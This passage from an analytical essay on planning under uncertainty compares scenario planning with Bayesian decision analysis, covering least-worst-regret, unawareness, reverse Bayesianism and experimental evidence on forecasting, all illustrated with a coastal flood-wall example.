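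The division works badly if the authority puts the wrong uncertainty into the scenarios. Suppose it analysed a fast rise and a slow rise as separate scenarios. The high wall would be better in the fast scenario, at 100 against 110, and the low wall in the slow one. Neither analysis would give the gauges any value, because within each scenario the authority already knows how fast the sea is rising. Any uncertainty that later observations will help to settle needs to be a branch inside the analysis, with a probability, but people may be unable to agree on that probability. In *Decision making for future energy systems*, a report for Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, Dent, French and Zachary concede that there is no entirely consistent way to handle uncertainty that changes over time without using probabilities. For uncertainties left without probabilities, they recommend separate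 scenarios and informed judgement. This may be sensible, but it does not put a figure on the value of waiting for those uncertainties to resolve.

The planner also has to combine the results from the separate scenarios. People often look for a "robust" plan, one whose score varies little between scenarios. A small example from Stewart and colleagues, restated here with two villages, shows how this can mislead. Under plan A, both villages flood in one scenario and both stay dry in the other. Under plan B, a different village floods in each scenario. Plan B's total score is steadier, so it looks more robust. A council that cares most about treating the villages alike, which total scores don't measure, may still prefer plan A.

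Their remedy is to give each goal a separate weight in each scenario. The council would have to say whether keeping the first village dry matters more when the second is flooded or when it is dry too. This makes the question of fairness explicit. It also brings back something close to a probability, because most people will give less weight to results in a scenario they think unlikely. Dent and colleagues suggest treating these weights as measures of importance, since a planner may also want to show that someone has considered an extreme but improbable risk.

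### Ofgem's advisers on least worst regret

British electricity planners have often avoided such weights by using Savage's rule, which they call "least worst regret". Many regard the result as objective because nobody has to say which scenario is more likely. Dent and colleagues told Ofgem that they were "very uncomfortable" with this view.

Their main objection is that a few extreme scenarios decide the result. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves that two scenarios are enough to decide it when the planner is choosing an amount, such as how much generating capacity to buy, and costs follow a smooth U-shaped curve. The same reasoning applies to a wall that could be any height. Each scenario has a best height, and regret grows as the wall gets higher or lower than that. Raising the wall increases regret in the mildest scenario and reduces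 it in the most severe one, and the largest regret is smallest at the height where the two are equal.

Suppose the best heights in four scenarios are 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 3 metres, and that each centimetre of error in either direction adds the same regret. The rule gives a height of 2 metres, and would still do so if the authority added a hundred scenarios with best heights between 1 and 1.5 metres. Replacing the 3-metre scenario with a 5-metre one would raise the result to 3 metres. In practice, whoever writes the most extreme scenarios largely sets the height, and Dent and colleagues point out that this may be an analyst working far from the people responsible for the decision.

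Zachary raises the further problem that the choice between two plans can depend on a third plan that nobody would choose. In the flood wall example, the low wall again costs 70 on average if the rise is slow and 140 if it is fast, against 100 for the high wall. Suppose someone also proposes an earth bank that would cost 20 if the rise is slow but 300, including damage, if it is fast.

| Plans in the comparison | High wall's largest regret | Low wall's largest regret | Better of the two |
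|---|---|---|---|
| The two walls, with the low one raised on "fast" | 30 | 40 | High wall |
| The same, plus a low wall that is never raised | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| The same, plus the earth bank | 80 | 50 | Low wall |

The earth bank has a regret of 200 if the rise is fast, so the rule rejects it. But the bank costs so little when the rise is slow that including it raises the regret of both walls in that case, which counts more heavily against the high wall. A Bayesian's choice between the walls wouldn't change, because their expected costs don't depend on the other options. Wald's rule of comparing worst-case costs also ranks the walls the same way with or without the bank, although a single dire scenario can decide its result even when that scenario is very unlikely.

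Dent and colleagues also question whether planners can compare regrets between scenarios at all. A loss of 50 may be a nuisance to a growing town and a disaster to a shrinking one. People's values may also change over several decades. Employers and workers, for example, changed their minds about working from home within months of the first coronavirus lockdown.

These objections are strongest against using the rule to make the final choice, and weaker against using regret to find where a plan does badly, as robust decision making does. Dent and colleagues think that method differs from traditional analysis mainly in emphasis. They propose looking for good plans in a core set of scenarios that seem about equally plausible, then testing those plans against rougher, more extreme scenarios. Software would let decision-makers change the scenarios' weights and see when the best plan changed. National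 Grid's planners already calculated "switching probabilities" of this kind for pairs of scenarios. For the two walls, the switching probability is 3/7.

Even so, Dent and colleagues advise against settling on one set of probabilities for the scenarios, although they consider the Bayesian approach best for Ofgem. Unlike the faces of a die, scenarios can share assumptions, and together they leave out most of what could happen. For example, in 1990, when the web was a new project at the CERN physics laboratory, hardly anyone outside science fiction imagined how much of society would rely on it within 30 years.

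## What to do when the event was not in the plan

People can disagree about an event's probability only if someone has thought of the event. Suppose that in year 8 water comes up through the gravel under the flood authority's wall. The authority's tree had no branch for this event, and no gauge reading could have added one.

This is unawareness, which means that a planner's list of possible events omits one that can happen. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision without further evidence or reflection. Unawareness therefore includes possibilities nobody has thought of yet, such as global warming for the first industrialists, and ones people know about but overlook. The gravel probably belongs to the second kind, since a geologist could have pointed it out.

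Bayes' rule can't repair the omission. It multiplies an event's old probability, so an event that starts at zero stays at zero. The gravel was never assigned a probability at all, and the probabilities of the listed events already add up to one. Karni and Vierø (2010) write in *Reverse Bayesianism* that a Bayesian's universe shrinks as information arrives, since evidence can rule out possibilities but can't add new ones.

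### Savage's small worlds

Savage, whose axioms support much of Bayesian decision theory, knew that nobody could list every possible event. He contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of their life, covering every detail of every possible future. Savage called this ridiculous and thought that people couldn't even plan a picnic that way.

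Savage therefore applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions of the part of reality that matters to a decision, such as the authority's tree. Each event in a small world stands for many events in a larger one, so "fast rise" covers thousands of possible sea-level histories. He worked on how the small and larger worlds should agree, but he couldn't give a rule for choosing a small world and left that to judgement and experience. If the authority chooses a bad one, it can calculate everything correctly and still choose the wrong wall.

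### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø wanted a rule for moving to a larger list of states. They build the list from the available acts and their possible consequences, and each state gives the consequence of every act. With two acts (the two walls) and two consequences ("dry" and "flooded"), there are four states. Adding a third consequence, such as salt in the drinking wells, raises the number to nine. Adding a third act instead, such as installing pumps, raises it from four to eight, because each original state splits in two.

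A high wall might trap rainwater and flood a town that a low wall would have kept dry. This is one of the original four states, but it looks impossible until the planner thinks of trapped rainwater. Karni and Vierø treat discovering such a link as another way for the list of states considered possible to grow. In their example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever, a connection the doctors hadn't considered.

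Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged after a discovery. Suppose the authority gives a fast rise a probability of 0.4 and a slow one 0.6, then hears of a third possibility, the collapse of an ice sheet, which would send the sea over either wall. If it gives the collapse 0.1, the others fall to 0.36 and 0.54. If scientists later rule out a collapse, Bayes' rule divides both figures by 0.9 and restores 0.4 and 0.6, which explains the name.

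The authority can now recalculate. Suppose a collapse would force the town to move, at a cost of 200 in addition to what it had already spent on the wall. The expected cost of the high wall rises from 100 to 120, and that of the low wall from 98 to about 114, provided the council doesn't waste money raising it. The low wall's advantage grows because a collapse wastes less money if the wall is low. However, the authority has to supply the 0.1 itself, because the rule doesn't provide it.

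### When a discovery changes the ratios

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a man's partner has told him that she must work late, but he sees her entering his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, and it would be odd to call him irrational for thinking so.

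The same thing could happen to the flood authority. Suppose its officials once put the chance of a fast rise at 25%. They then found a harbour record showing that high tides had been climbing more quickly, and judged this twice as likely under a fast rise as under a slow one. That doubled the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which is how they reached 40%. A retired harbour pilot then points out that dredging the channel could have let higher tides in. The officials knew about the dredging but had never connected it with the tides. If they decide that the dredging would have produced the same record under either rise, the record is not evidence for either, and they should go back to 25%.

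Under reverse Bayesianism, they would keep the ratio at 2:3. The difference affects the plan because, of the three triggers compared earlier, 10 centimetres was best at 40% but 12 centimetres is best at 25%.

A defender could split the change into two steps, in which the officials first add dredging to the list with the old ratios intact and then learn something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to prompt the second step, since the pilot brought an idea but no new measurements. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but in his version the planner first settles how the list has changed and then how to extend the old beliefs to it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) offer another repair, in which a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities as well as add new ones.

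I think the objection succeeds against reverse Bayesianism as a universal rule, but the rule is still a sensible default. If the authority learns that a reservoir upstream could burst, it has no reason to think differently about the sea, so it should keep the old ratio. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule in cases like this, where the discovery doesn't affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a discovery is of this kind.

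### The catch-all event

The authority could try to prepare by adding a catch-all event, "something else", to its list from the start and giving it a probability. But to update that probability with Bayes' rule after a "fast" reading, the authority needs to know how likely the reading is if something else happens. That depends on the cause. Water in the gravel wouldn't affect the gauges, while a collapsing ice sheet would almost certainly produce a "fast" reading. The authority would have to average over all the possible causes, which it can't do when nobody has described them.

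Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a planner can make sense of "every other way the world might be", because that would require grasping the whole set of possibilities. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the planner suspects is missing. Its probability can come from experience. If something unlisted upset three of the last 20 comparable flood schemes, 15% would be a reasonable start. They add that a planner who puts "something else" at 10% today, but expects to put it at 20% on average once she knows what it contains, should already put it at 20%, unless she thinks finding out will impair her judgement.

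The consequences are harder to value. On the listed events, the low wall is better by 2. Let q be the probability of something else, and d the extra cost of having the low wall instead of the high one if it happens. The low wall remains the better choice only if:

q × d < 2(1 − q)

If q is 10%, d must be below 18, but if q is 2%, d can be as high as 98. Because d includes the cost of the walls, it is −40 for an event that does the same damage with either wall, provided the council hasn't raised the low one. Such an event favours the low wall, as the ice-sheet collapse did. The authority needs to estimate only d, the difference between the walls, but has to do so for an event it can't describe.

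Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policymaker considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. She might prefer to use it in every outcome she can list and still refuse, because she fears outcomes she hasn't thought of. They think her refusal is consistent with expected utility if she gives the catch-all a low enough value. Karni and Vierø (2016) formalize such choices by assigning a utility to consequences that are unimaginable and may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson interpret this utility as a measure of how much someone likes surprises in general. They would rather the policymaker reasoned from the past, for instance from a record of new technologies that disrupted nature and society in ways nobody foresaw.

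That is better than a taste for surprises, but an official could still defend either wall by choosing a suitable d. The catch-all should count against an option only if there is some reason to expect surprises to hurt that option more. One reason to expect them to hurt the low wall less is that it leaves 40 unspent, which the town could use against the gravel or anything else.

### Whether scenarios lengthen the list

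Scenario planners would rather identify the events missing from a plan than estimate how likely they are. Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, write that the greatest benefit of scenarios is probably that they help decision-makers see risks they would otherwise miss, but they don't test this claim. In their method, which they illustrate with the purchase of army vehicles, people invent the scenarios and a computer generates many versions of each. The computer can vary the number and timing of the tasks the vehicles must perform, but it can't add a kind of future that nobody invented.

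The claim that writing scenarios leads planners to consider more possible events is plausible but largely untested. A fair test would ask one group to write scenarios and a similar group to list what might happen, then count years later how many of the events that mattered each group had included. The well-known cases have no second group. Shell's planners foresaw an oil crisis but not the fall of the Berlin Wall, and the tests of the Polyscene program came after the events. Without a comparison group or random selection, these cases can't show how often scenarios omit the important event, or whether a plain list would have done as well.

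A scenario team can improve its chances of covering an unforeseen event by using broad categories. Steele and Stefánsson suggest treating scenario planning as an attempt to cover the whole range of possibilities roughly, so that later discoveries only fill in details. The authority could have listed "water reaches the homes without coming over the wall". That category would have covered the gravel, trapped rain and burst drains, and the authority could have budgeted for pumps before knowing which to expect.

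A response planned for a whole category of events can fail if the details of the event matter more than the team assumed. Pumps that clear a burst drain in a day may be useless against groundwater that returns with every tide. The surprise may also fall outside every category the team planned for, as when residents decide that they care about the salt marsh.

### French's parallel small worlds

French, who worked on the British nuclear study and the Ofgem report, has tried to fit scenarios into a Bayesian view. He uses Cynefin, a classification of problems by the management writer David Snowden. In "knowable" problems, people understand the causes well enough to build a model and estimate its numbers. French would use ordinary Bayesian analysis for these. In "complex" problems, people can suggest causes but can't say with confidence how they work. French sees scenarios as a way to move from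 complex problems to knowable ones. Each scenario becomes a small world with its own Bayesian analysis, as in the nuclear study.

Savage's small worlds fit inside one another, and all of them are supposed to contain what will actually happen, so a Bayesian can expect people with different starting beliefs to converge as evidence accumulates. French's worlds sit side by side, and some may describe futures that nobody expects. Evidence may never bring them together. Numbers from different worlds are comparable only if everyone uses a common scale for their judgements, for example by comparing each event with a spin of the same fair wheel. French admits that people find it hard to make consistent judgements about a world they don't believe in, and that the link between model and reality weakens.

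French's proposal divides the work sensibly between scenario planners and Bayesians while they are still forming a view of the problem. It doesn't solve the problem of the gravel, which can be missing from four small worlds as easily as from one. But French also recognises that people can move backwards when something they thought they understood turns out to work differently. Planners can prepare for that by stating in the plan when to stop calculating and return to the list.

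### What a plan can say about unlisted events

A Bayesian planner can test whether all the scenarios on the list may be wrong. Suppose the gauge in year 20 shows a rise of 30 centimetres, where the model predicted about 16 for a fast rise and 8 for a slow one. With the scatter assumed earlier, a reading that high has only about one chance in 600 if the rise is fast, and far less if it is slow. Bayes' rule compares only these two explanations, so it makes the authority 99.7% sure of a fast rise even though both fit the reading badly. A planner who also checks how unlikely the reading is under a fast rise will see that both may be wrong.

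The authority can turn this into a general stop rule that pauses the next irreversible step if a reading would be very unlikely in every listed future, or if water enters the town by a route that no branch describes. The second condition is needed because the gauges will never detect the gravel. Pausing is also risky because the low wall may fail in year 30 and takes ten years to raise, so a cautious council could pause until it was too late to build. The rule should therefore set a deadline for the review and list the work that continues in the meantime, such as design and temporary barriers.

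Adaptive planners can add reviews on fixed dates, because a trigger responds only to what someone has chosen to watch. Each review should reconsider which events are on the list as well as update the numbers. Scenario planners can help by inviting people who had no part in the original plan, including the geologist, and asking what has happened that they would not have expected from any of the scenarios.

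Reserves help only if the council can spend them on something new. The fund of 50 for raising the wall can't pay for pumps if its rules restrict it to the wall. A general reserve could, but a later council will also find it easier to spend on something unrelated. One compromise is to keep most of the money for the wall and set aside a smaller sum for flood damage or defence, whatever the cause.

Reversible steps make sense even when nobody can guess the surprise. The empty strip behind the wall was meant for the builders' machinery, but it could also hold a drainage ditch or a pumping station. To keep this flexibility, the town goes without the houses it could build there each year. A Bayesian would ask how much the strip is worth against events nobody has listed, but couldn't get a firm figure from the catch-all. The authority can still compare the rent it gives up with the cost of buying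 the land back after someone has built on it, estimating both from local prices.

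## Whether people revise better with scenarios or with probabilities

Scenario planners claim that someone who has worked through a story about a shrinking town will notice sooner when the town starts to shrink. Bayesian calculations assume that the council in year 20 will weigh the gauge reading correctly and act on it. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of both claims. A full test would have to follow organisations for years to see which revised their plans well, but most experiments last less than a day, so they show what people believe or choose just after an exercise.

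### Scenarios and confidence

Scenario planners often argue that imagining several futures cures overconfidence. Schoemaker tested this in two experiments published in 1993. MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges widened after they worked with scenarios, but there was no control group, so the students may have widened them only because they had thought about the question twice. Wider ranges are also an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow.

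Schoemaker suggested that scenarios counter one bias with another. People believe detailed stories too readily, a problem Morgan and Keith criticized in the emissions scenarios, but this tendency may get them to take an unwelcome future seriously.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the opposite. They gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since someone can feel surer of a forecast and still put a wide range around it. Kuhn and Sniezek asked people both for ranges and for how confident they felt, and the number and type of scenarios did affect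 how uncertain people were about the quantities.

Both experiments used students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied transport executives, consultants and government planners at three American agencies. The experts judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each filled in a questionnaire a few days before a workshop, spent the morning of it on one scenario, and heard about the others in the afternoon. At an ocean port, 70% of the individual judgements changed, in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence in it. Average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 before the exercise to 0.814 after it, because the rises and falls nearly cancelled out.

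### What the transport experts changed

The port's experts tended to change their judgements in line with their group's scenario. Of all the changes they made after the morning session, 47% were favourable to the investment being judged and 53% were unfavourable. The favourable share was 63% when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share was 69% when the group had found it wasteful.

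Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for all the experts at the port. This suggests that scenarios may have less effect on the managers Wack most wanted to reach, those with a settled picture of their business. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that someone who is already certain cannot become more certain when a scenario agrees with them, which could also explain the lower figure.

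This study also had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. Some of the judgements would have changed anyway, since people often answer the same question differently a few days later. The experts had just voted on the investments by placing poker chips on a shared sheet, and some may have answered the next questionnaire to match their votes.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. They could commit the money to specific projects, set it aside for a type of infrastructure without naming projects, or choose something in between. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after the exercise, and support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The statistical tests treated all 351 answers as independent even though each expert gave 13 of them, so the evidence is weaker than it would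 be from 351 independent answers.

This result is more directly relevant to revision than the others, since a plan that commits all the money at the start leaves little to revise. But flexible plans can be a mistake: the flood authority's extendable wall is a good choice only if the gauges are accurate. A workshop that made officials favour flexible plans in general would push them towards the extendable wall even if the gauges were poor.

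### Choosing with scenarios or with forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) made the most direct comparison in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants recommended a way to manage a fishery that would meet several goals under great uncertainty. They explored a large set of strategies with a computer tool, which was built around scenarios for one group and forecasts for the other. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well over the whole range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

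Whether they chose better depends on how likely those futures were. If the chance of a fast rise in sea level is 10%, the low wall has an expected cost of 77, and an authority that builds the high wall because it has been thinking about the worst case spends 23 more than that. If the chance is 60%, building the high wall saves money on average. Scenarios and forecasts led people to different choices in the experiment, so planners have reason to decide beforehand how much weight to give the worst case.

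Meissner and Wulf (2013) report a clearer benefit in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions, and people can feel good about a decision that turns out badly.

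The same problem affects the experiment in Ram (2012), *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*. Ram scored each option on several goals under a large set of extreme scenarios, and replaced the usual narratives with brief snapshots of an end state. The experiment examined whether participants had enough information, considered a wide range of possibilities, improved their options and were satisfied with the process, and how long they took. Ram concludes that the combined method mainly helps people give their judgements more efficiently and find more robust options. But a snapshot, like the two-by-two grid, does little to help the council recognise which scenario is unfolding.

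*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* found that people in four companies described themselves as more intuitive decision-makers after a scenario exercise, but this study too had no control group. Intuition works best for people who have met many similar cases, and few council members decide more than once whether to raise a sea wall.

### How stories raise probabilities

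Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and often change their minds, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Econlib (2006) describes his chapter on scenarios as an exception. Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how a country's future might unfold, for example whether Quebec would leave Canada. The more possibilities they imagined, the more probability they assigned, until the total exceeded one. Foxes were especially prone to this, which CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists as the danger of being open-minded.

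Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found the same pattern in 1994 with a simpler task. One group estimated a 58% chance that a random death was due to natural causes. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. Each cause brought more deaths to mind than the general label did.

Planners can easily rescale probabilities that add up to more than 100%, but rescaling doesn't remove the bias when some stories are inflated more than others. Suppose the flood authority's officials put a fast rise at 40%, write their four stories, and then give 25% to each of the two stories with a fast rise and 35% to each of the two with a slow one. The total is 120%, and dividing by it puts a fast rise at 42%, close to their original estimate. But if the flooded streets in the fast stories were more vivid and the officials gave those stories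 35% each, the rescaled figure would be 50%, and the authority would build the high wall because those stories were better written. Scenario planners who never ask for probabilities avoid totals above 100%, but they also lose the only sign that the stories have inflated people's estimates.

Scenarios can also distort how people read new data. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of demand for six products over the past 20 weeks. The researchers generated the figures at random around an average of 125, so 125 was always the best forecast for the next week. One group saw only the graphs. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either a mild or a strong version.

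| | Average forecast error |
|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Statistical software | 10.7 |

The scenarios made the errors about 40% larger, and the students' production decisions also got worse. Goodwin and colleagues think the students picked whichever story agreed with the latest figure. If demand had just risen by chance, the optimistic story seemed to explain the rise, and the students ignored the other one. The scenarios also didn't make the students more cautious. Nearly all of them, with or without scenarios, thought demand was far steadier than it was.

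Forecasting next week's phone sales differs greatly from Wack's work at Shell, and the students read other people's stories instead of writing their own. The result is still a warning for anyone using both scenarios and a gauge. After one high reading, a council that remembers the fast-rise story may be too ready to believe that the fast rise has begun. A trigger based on a ten-year average, like the one tested on the Afsluitdijk, makes this mistake less likely.

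A second, opposite scenario can strengthen the effect of the first, though planners usually hope it will balance it. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who had also seen an opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original one and were more confident in them. When people write their own scenarios, the information they receive beforehand can influence the result. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and students built very different scenarios after receiving a slanted but real account of the business environment. A flood authority that opens its workshop with a film about ice sheets should expect the film to influence the scenarios that participants write.

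### Forty-five minutes of training

The best evidence that training improves forecasts comes from a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The forecasters worked in teams, alone, or alone but able to see others' forecasts. Scenario training, which like probability training took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them against letting their probabilities add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

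The forecasters then spent months estimating the chances of political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, and could revise their answers whenever they liked. Mellers and colleagues graded them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

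Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. The timing is more revealing. Averaging the published scores over the three ways of working gives these improvements over no training:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario training | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Probability training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On these figures, scenario training improved people's first forecasts but did almost nothing for later ones, while probability training kept helping as news came in. The differences are small, and Mellers and colleagues did not test this pattern, so the evidence is only tentative. Working in a team improved later forecasts more than either kind of training. Among people with no training, those in teams scored better than those working alone by 0.02 in the first week and 0.09 in the last.

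The contest also favoured probabilities, because forecasters earned no points for thinking of an event that no question mentioned. And 45 minutes of instruction barely resembles scenario planning as Shell practised it. The evidence for probability training is stronger. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years.

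The questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas the flood authority has to look 20 years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* comes closer to that horizon, using forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody could check some of these forecasts until 2022. Specialists beat other experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Long-range probabilities can therefore be informative, but it is hard to tell in advance on which subjects.

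### Giving evidence its proper weight

In the 1960s, psychologists found that people revise their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. In Ward Edwards's best-known example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone chooses a bag by coin toss and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. If 8 of the 12 are red, most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70 to 80%, while Bayes' rule gives 97%. Edwards estimated that it takes between two and five observations to move people as far as one observation should.

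An error of this size could remove the reason for building the low wall. A "slow" reading should lower the chance of a fast rise from 40% to 14%. A council that gives the reading half its proper weight lowers it only to 25%, the threshold above which raising the wall is worthwhile. If the council gives the reading any less weight, it will raise the wall whatever the gauges show, and the authority should have built the high wall instead.

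People can also react too much to new evidence. Cade Massey and George Wu (2005) showed participants coloured balls and asked how likely it was that the source had switched from one mix of colours to another. People reacted too little when switches were common and the signal was clear, and too much when switches were rare and the signal was noisy. They focused on the balls and largely ignored how the source worked. Detecting a slow change with tide gauges is closer to the noisy case, so the council may well overreact to a single reading. A trigger set beforehand from the known error rates helps guard against both mistakes.

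*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 400,000 forecasts from four years of one forecasting tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less accurate forecasters tended to restate their first answer, or to revise rarely and by a lot. Forecasters chose for themselves when to revise, so the study doesn't show that making someone revise more often would improve their forecasts. Those who revised often may have been more accurate because they followed the news more closely.

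Small revisions are appropriate when evidence arrives in small pieces. An official who learns nothing for 20 years and then gets a reading that is right 80% of the time should raise a 40% probability to 73% at once. A planner who wants to revise in small steps has to arrange for evidence to arrive gradually, for instance by reporting gauge readings every year.

### Planning through a tree

A contingent plan also requires people to foresee their own later choices. Bone, Hey and Suckling (2009), in *Do People Plan?*, tested this with a small decision tree in which participants made two choices, each followed by a chance event. They set the payoffs so that anyone who preferred more money to less and thought ahead to the second choice would start down a particular branch, whatever their attitude to risk. More than half of the participants didn't appear to think ahead. Practice didn't help, except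 possibly when people had to commit to the second choice in advance. In an earlier experiment with longer trees, Hey and Knoll (2007) found that roughly half of the participants planned to the end and most of the others didn't plan ahead at all.

The flood authority's choice of wall has the same structure as the task in *Do People Plan?*, so officials who compare the walls by instinct are likely to neglect what the council will do in year 20. This supports working out the decision tree on paper.

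In the experiment reported in *Learning to Wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), practice helped people decide when to invest. Participants watched a project's value drift up and down at random and chose when to pay a fixed cost to take it. The project could vanish at any moment, but the best policy was to wait until its value was well above the cost. People came close to this policy when it required only a little patience. When it required more, they invested too early at first and came close only in the last of several blocks of 20 rounds. A council gets only one round, but officials could practise on a simulated coast, which would be a better use of a workshop than reading four scenarios once.

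Even people who make a plan may drop it. In experiments by Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer (1999), participants had to take one gamble and could then take or refuse a second. They said beforehand what they would do after a win and after a loss, and Barkan and Busemeyer asked them again once they knew the result. Some people changed their minds, tending to refuse the second gamble after a win and to take it after a loss. They had learned nothing new about the odds of the second gamble, and they had already planned for both results of the first. A council that departs from its plan straight after a flood or a narrow escape from one may also be reacting to the outcome without having learned anything new.

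None of these experiments includes an event missing from the participants' list, although scenario planners expect to do best when such events occur. A simulation could test this. Teams of officials could run a town through 20 simulated years in two days, some with a worked-out decision tree, some with scenarios and some with both. The organisers would introduce events that the teams had planned for and others that they hadn't, and record who acted in time. The simulation would not capture the knowledge lost when one council replaces another. Schoemaker and Phadnis say that companies get the full benefit of scenarios only if they use them continually and connect them to other processes, which no single exercise can test. Research on AI tools for scenario planning is less developed. Chermack and colleagues report that several papers on the subject did not pass editing and review for their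 2026 special issue.

### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with probability forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). Planners would write scenarios for the distant future, then ask what they would expect to happen in the next few months or years if the world were heading towards each one. They would turn the answers into clusters of questions that forecasters can answer and that can later be checked against what happened. Changes in the forecasts would then show which scenario was becoming more likely.

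For the story of the shrinking town, the authority might ask whether a major insurer will stop covering the seafront by the end of next year. Suppose the officials think this has a 60% chance if the town is on its way to shrinking and a 10% chance if it is on its way to growing, and that forecasters put it at 30%. If p is the chance that the town is on its way to shrinking, then:

0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3

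This gives a p of 40%. If the forecast rises to 45%, p rises to 70%. The authority can then act before any insurer leaves, for example by paying into the reserve fund faster.

Each percentage point of error in the forecast becomes two points of error in p, because the event's probabilities in the two futures differ by only 50 points. That is tolerable here because 30% and 50% are both far above the roughly 5% at which the low wall starts to need the reserve fund.

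The method is much weaker for sea level. With the scatter assumed earlier, next year's gauge reading has a 51.7% chance of being above the midpoint between the two predicted levels if the rise is fast, and a 48.3% chance if it is slow. An error of one percentage point in that forecast would move the estimated probability of a fast rise by about 30 points. Good forecasters can't help when an outcome is almost equally likely in every scenario, as is often the case with slow physical changes.

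The tournaments provide good evidence for the proposal's use of short-range forecasts, but there is much less evidence for the step from those forecasts to the scenarios. The 60% and 10% are the officials' own judgements about futures that will happen at most once, so nobody can score them as the tournament scored its forecasters. Questions in a cluster also tend to share causes. One bad storm could drive out an insurer, lower house prices and reduce tax revenue. A planner who counts these as three independent signs will become far too sure that the town is shrinking.

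Forecasting questions drawn only from the scenarios also can't cover the water under the wall. The authority could let forecasters add their own questions, and revisit the list if one fits none of the scenarios.

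## What happens when the methods meet the same problem

Experiments on forecasters and workshops show how people use a method. To see what the method itself contributes, analysts can apply two methods to the same case, with the same model and uncertain futures, and compare the resulting plans.

### Two plans for a stretch of river

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applies both methods to the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river modelled on the Waal in the Dutch Rhine delta. Dikes line the river, a large city stands on higher ground, and villages, greenhouses and pastures cover the floodplain. The model runs for 100 years and adds up casualties, flood damage and the cost of protection. Kwakkel and colleagues varied the climate, land use, dike strength and the damage a flood does, and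 considered 20 possible measures, including higher dikes, wider river channels and houses on stilts.

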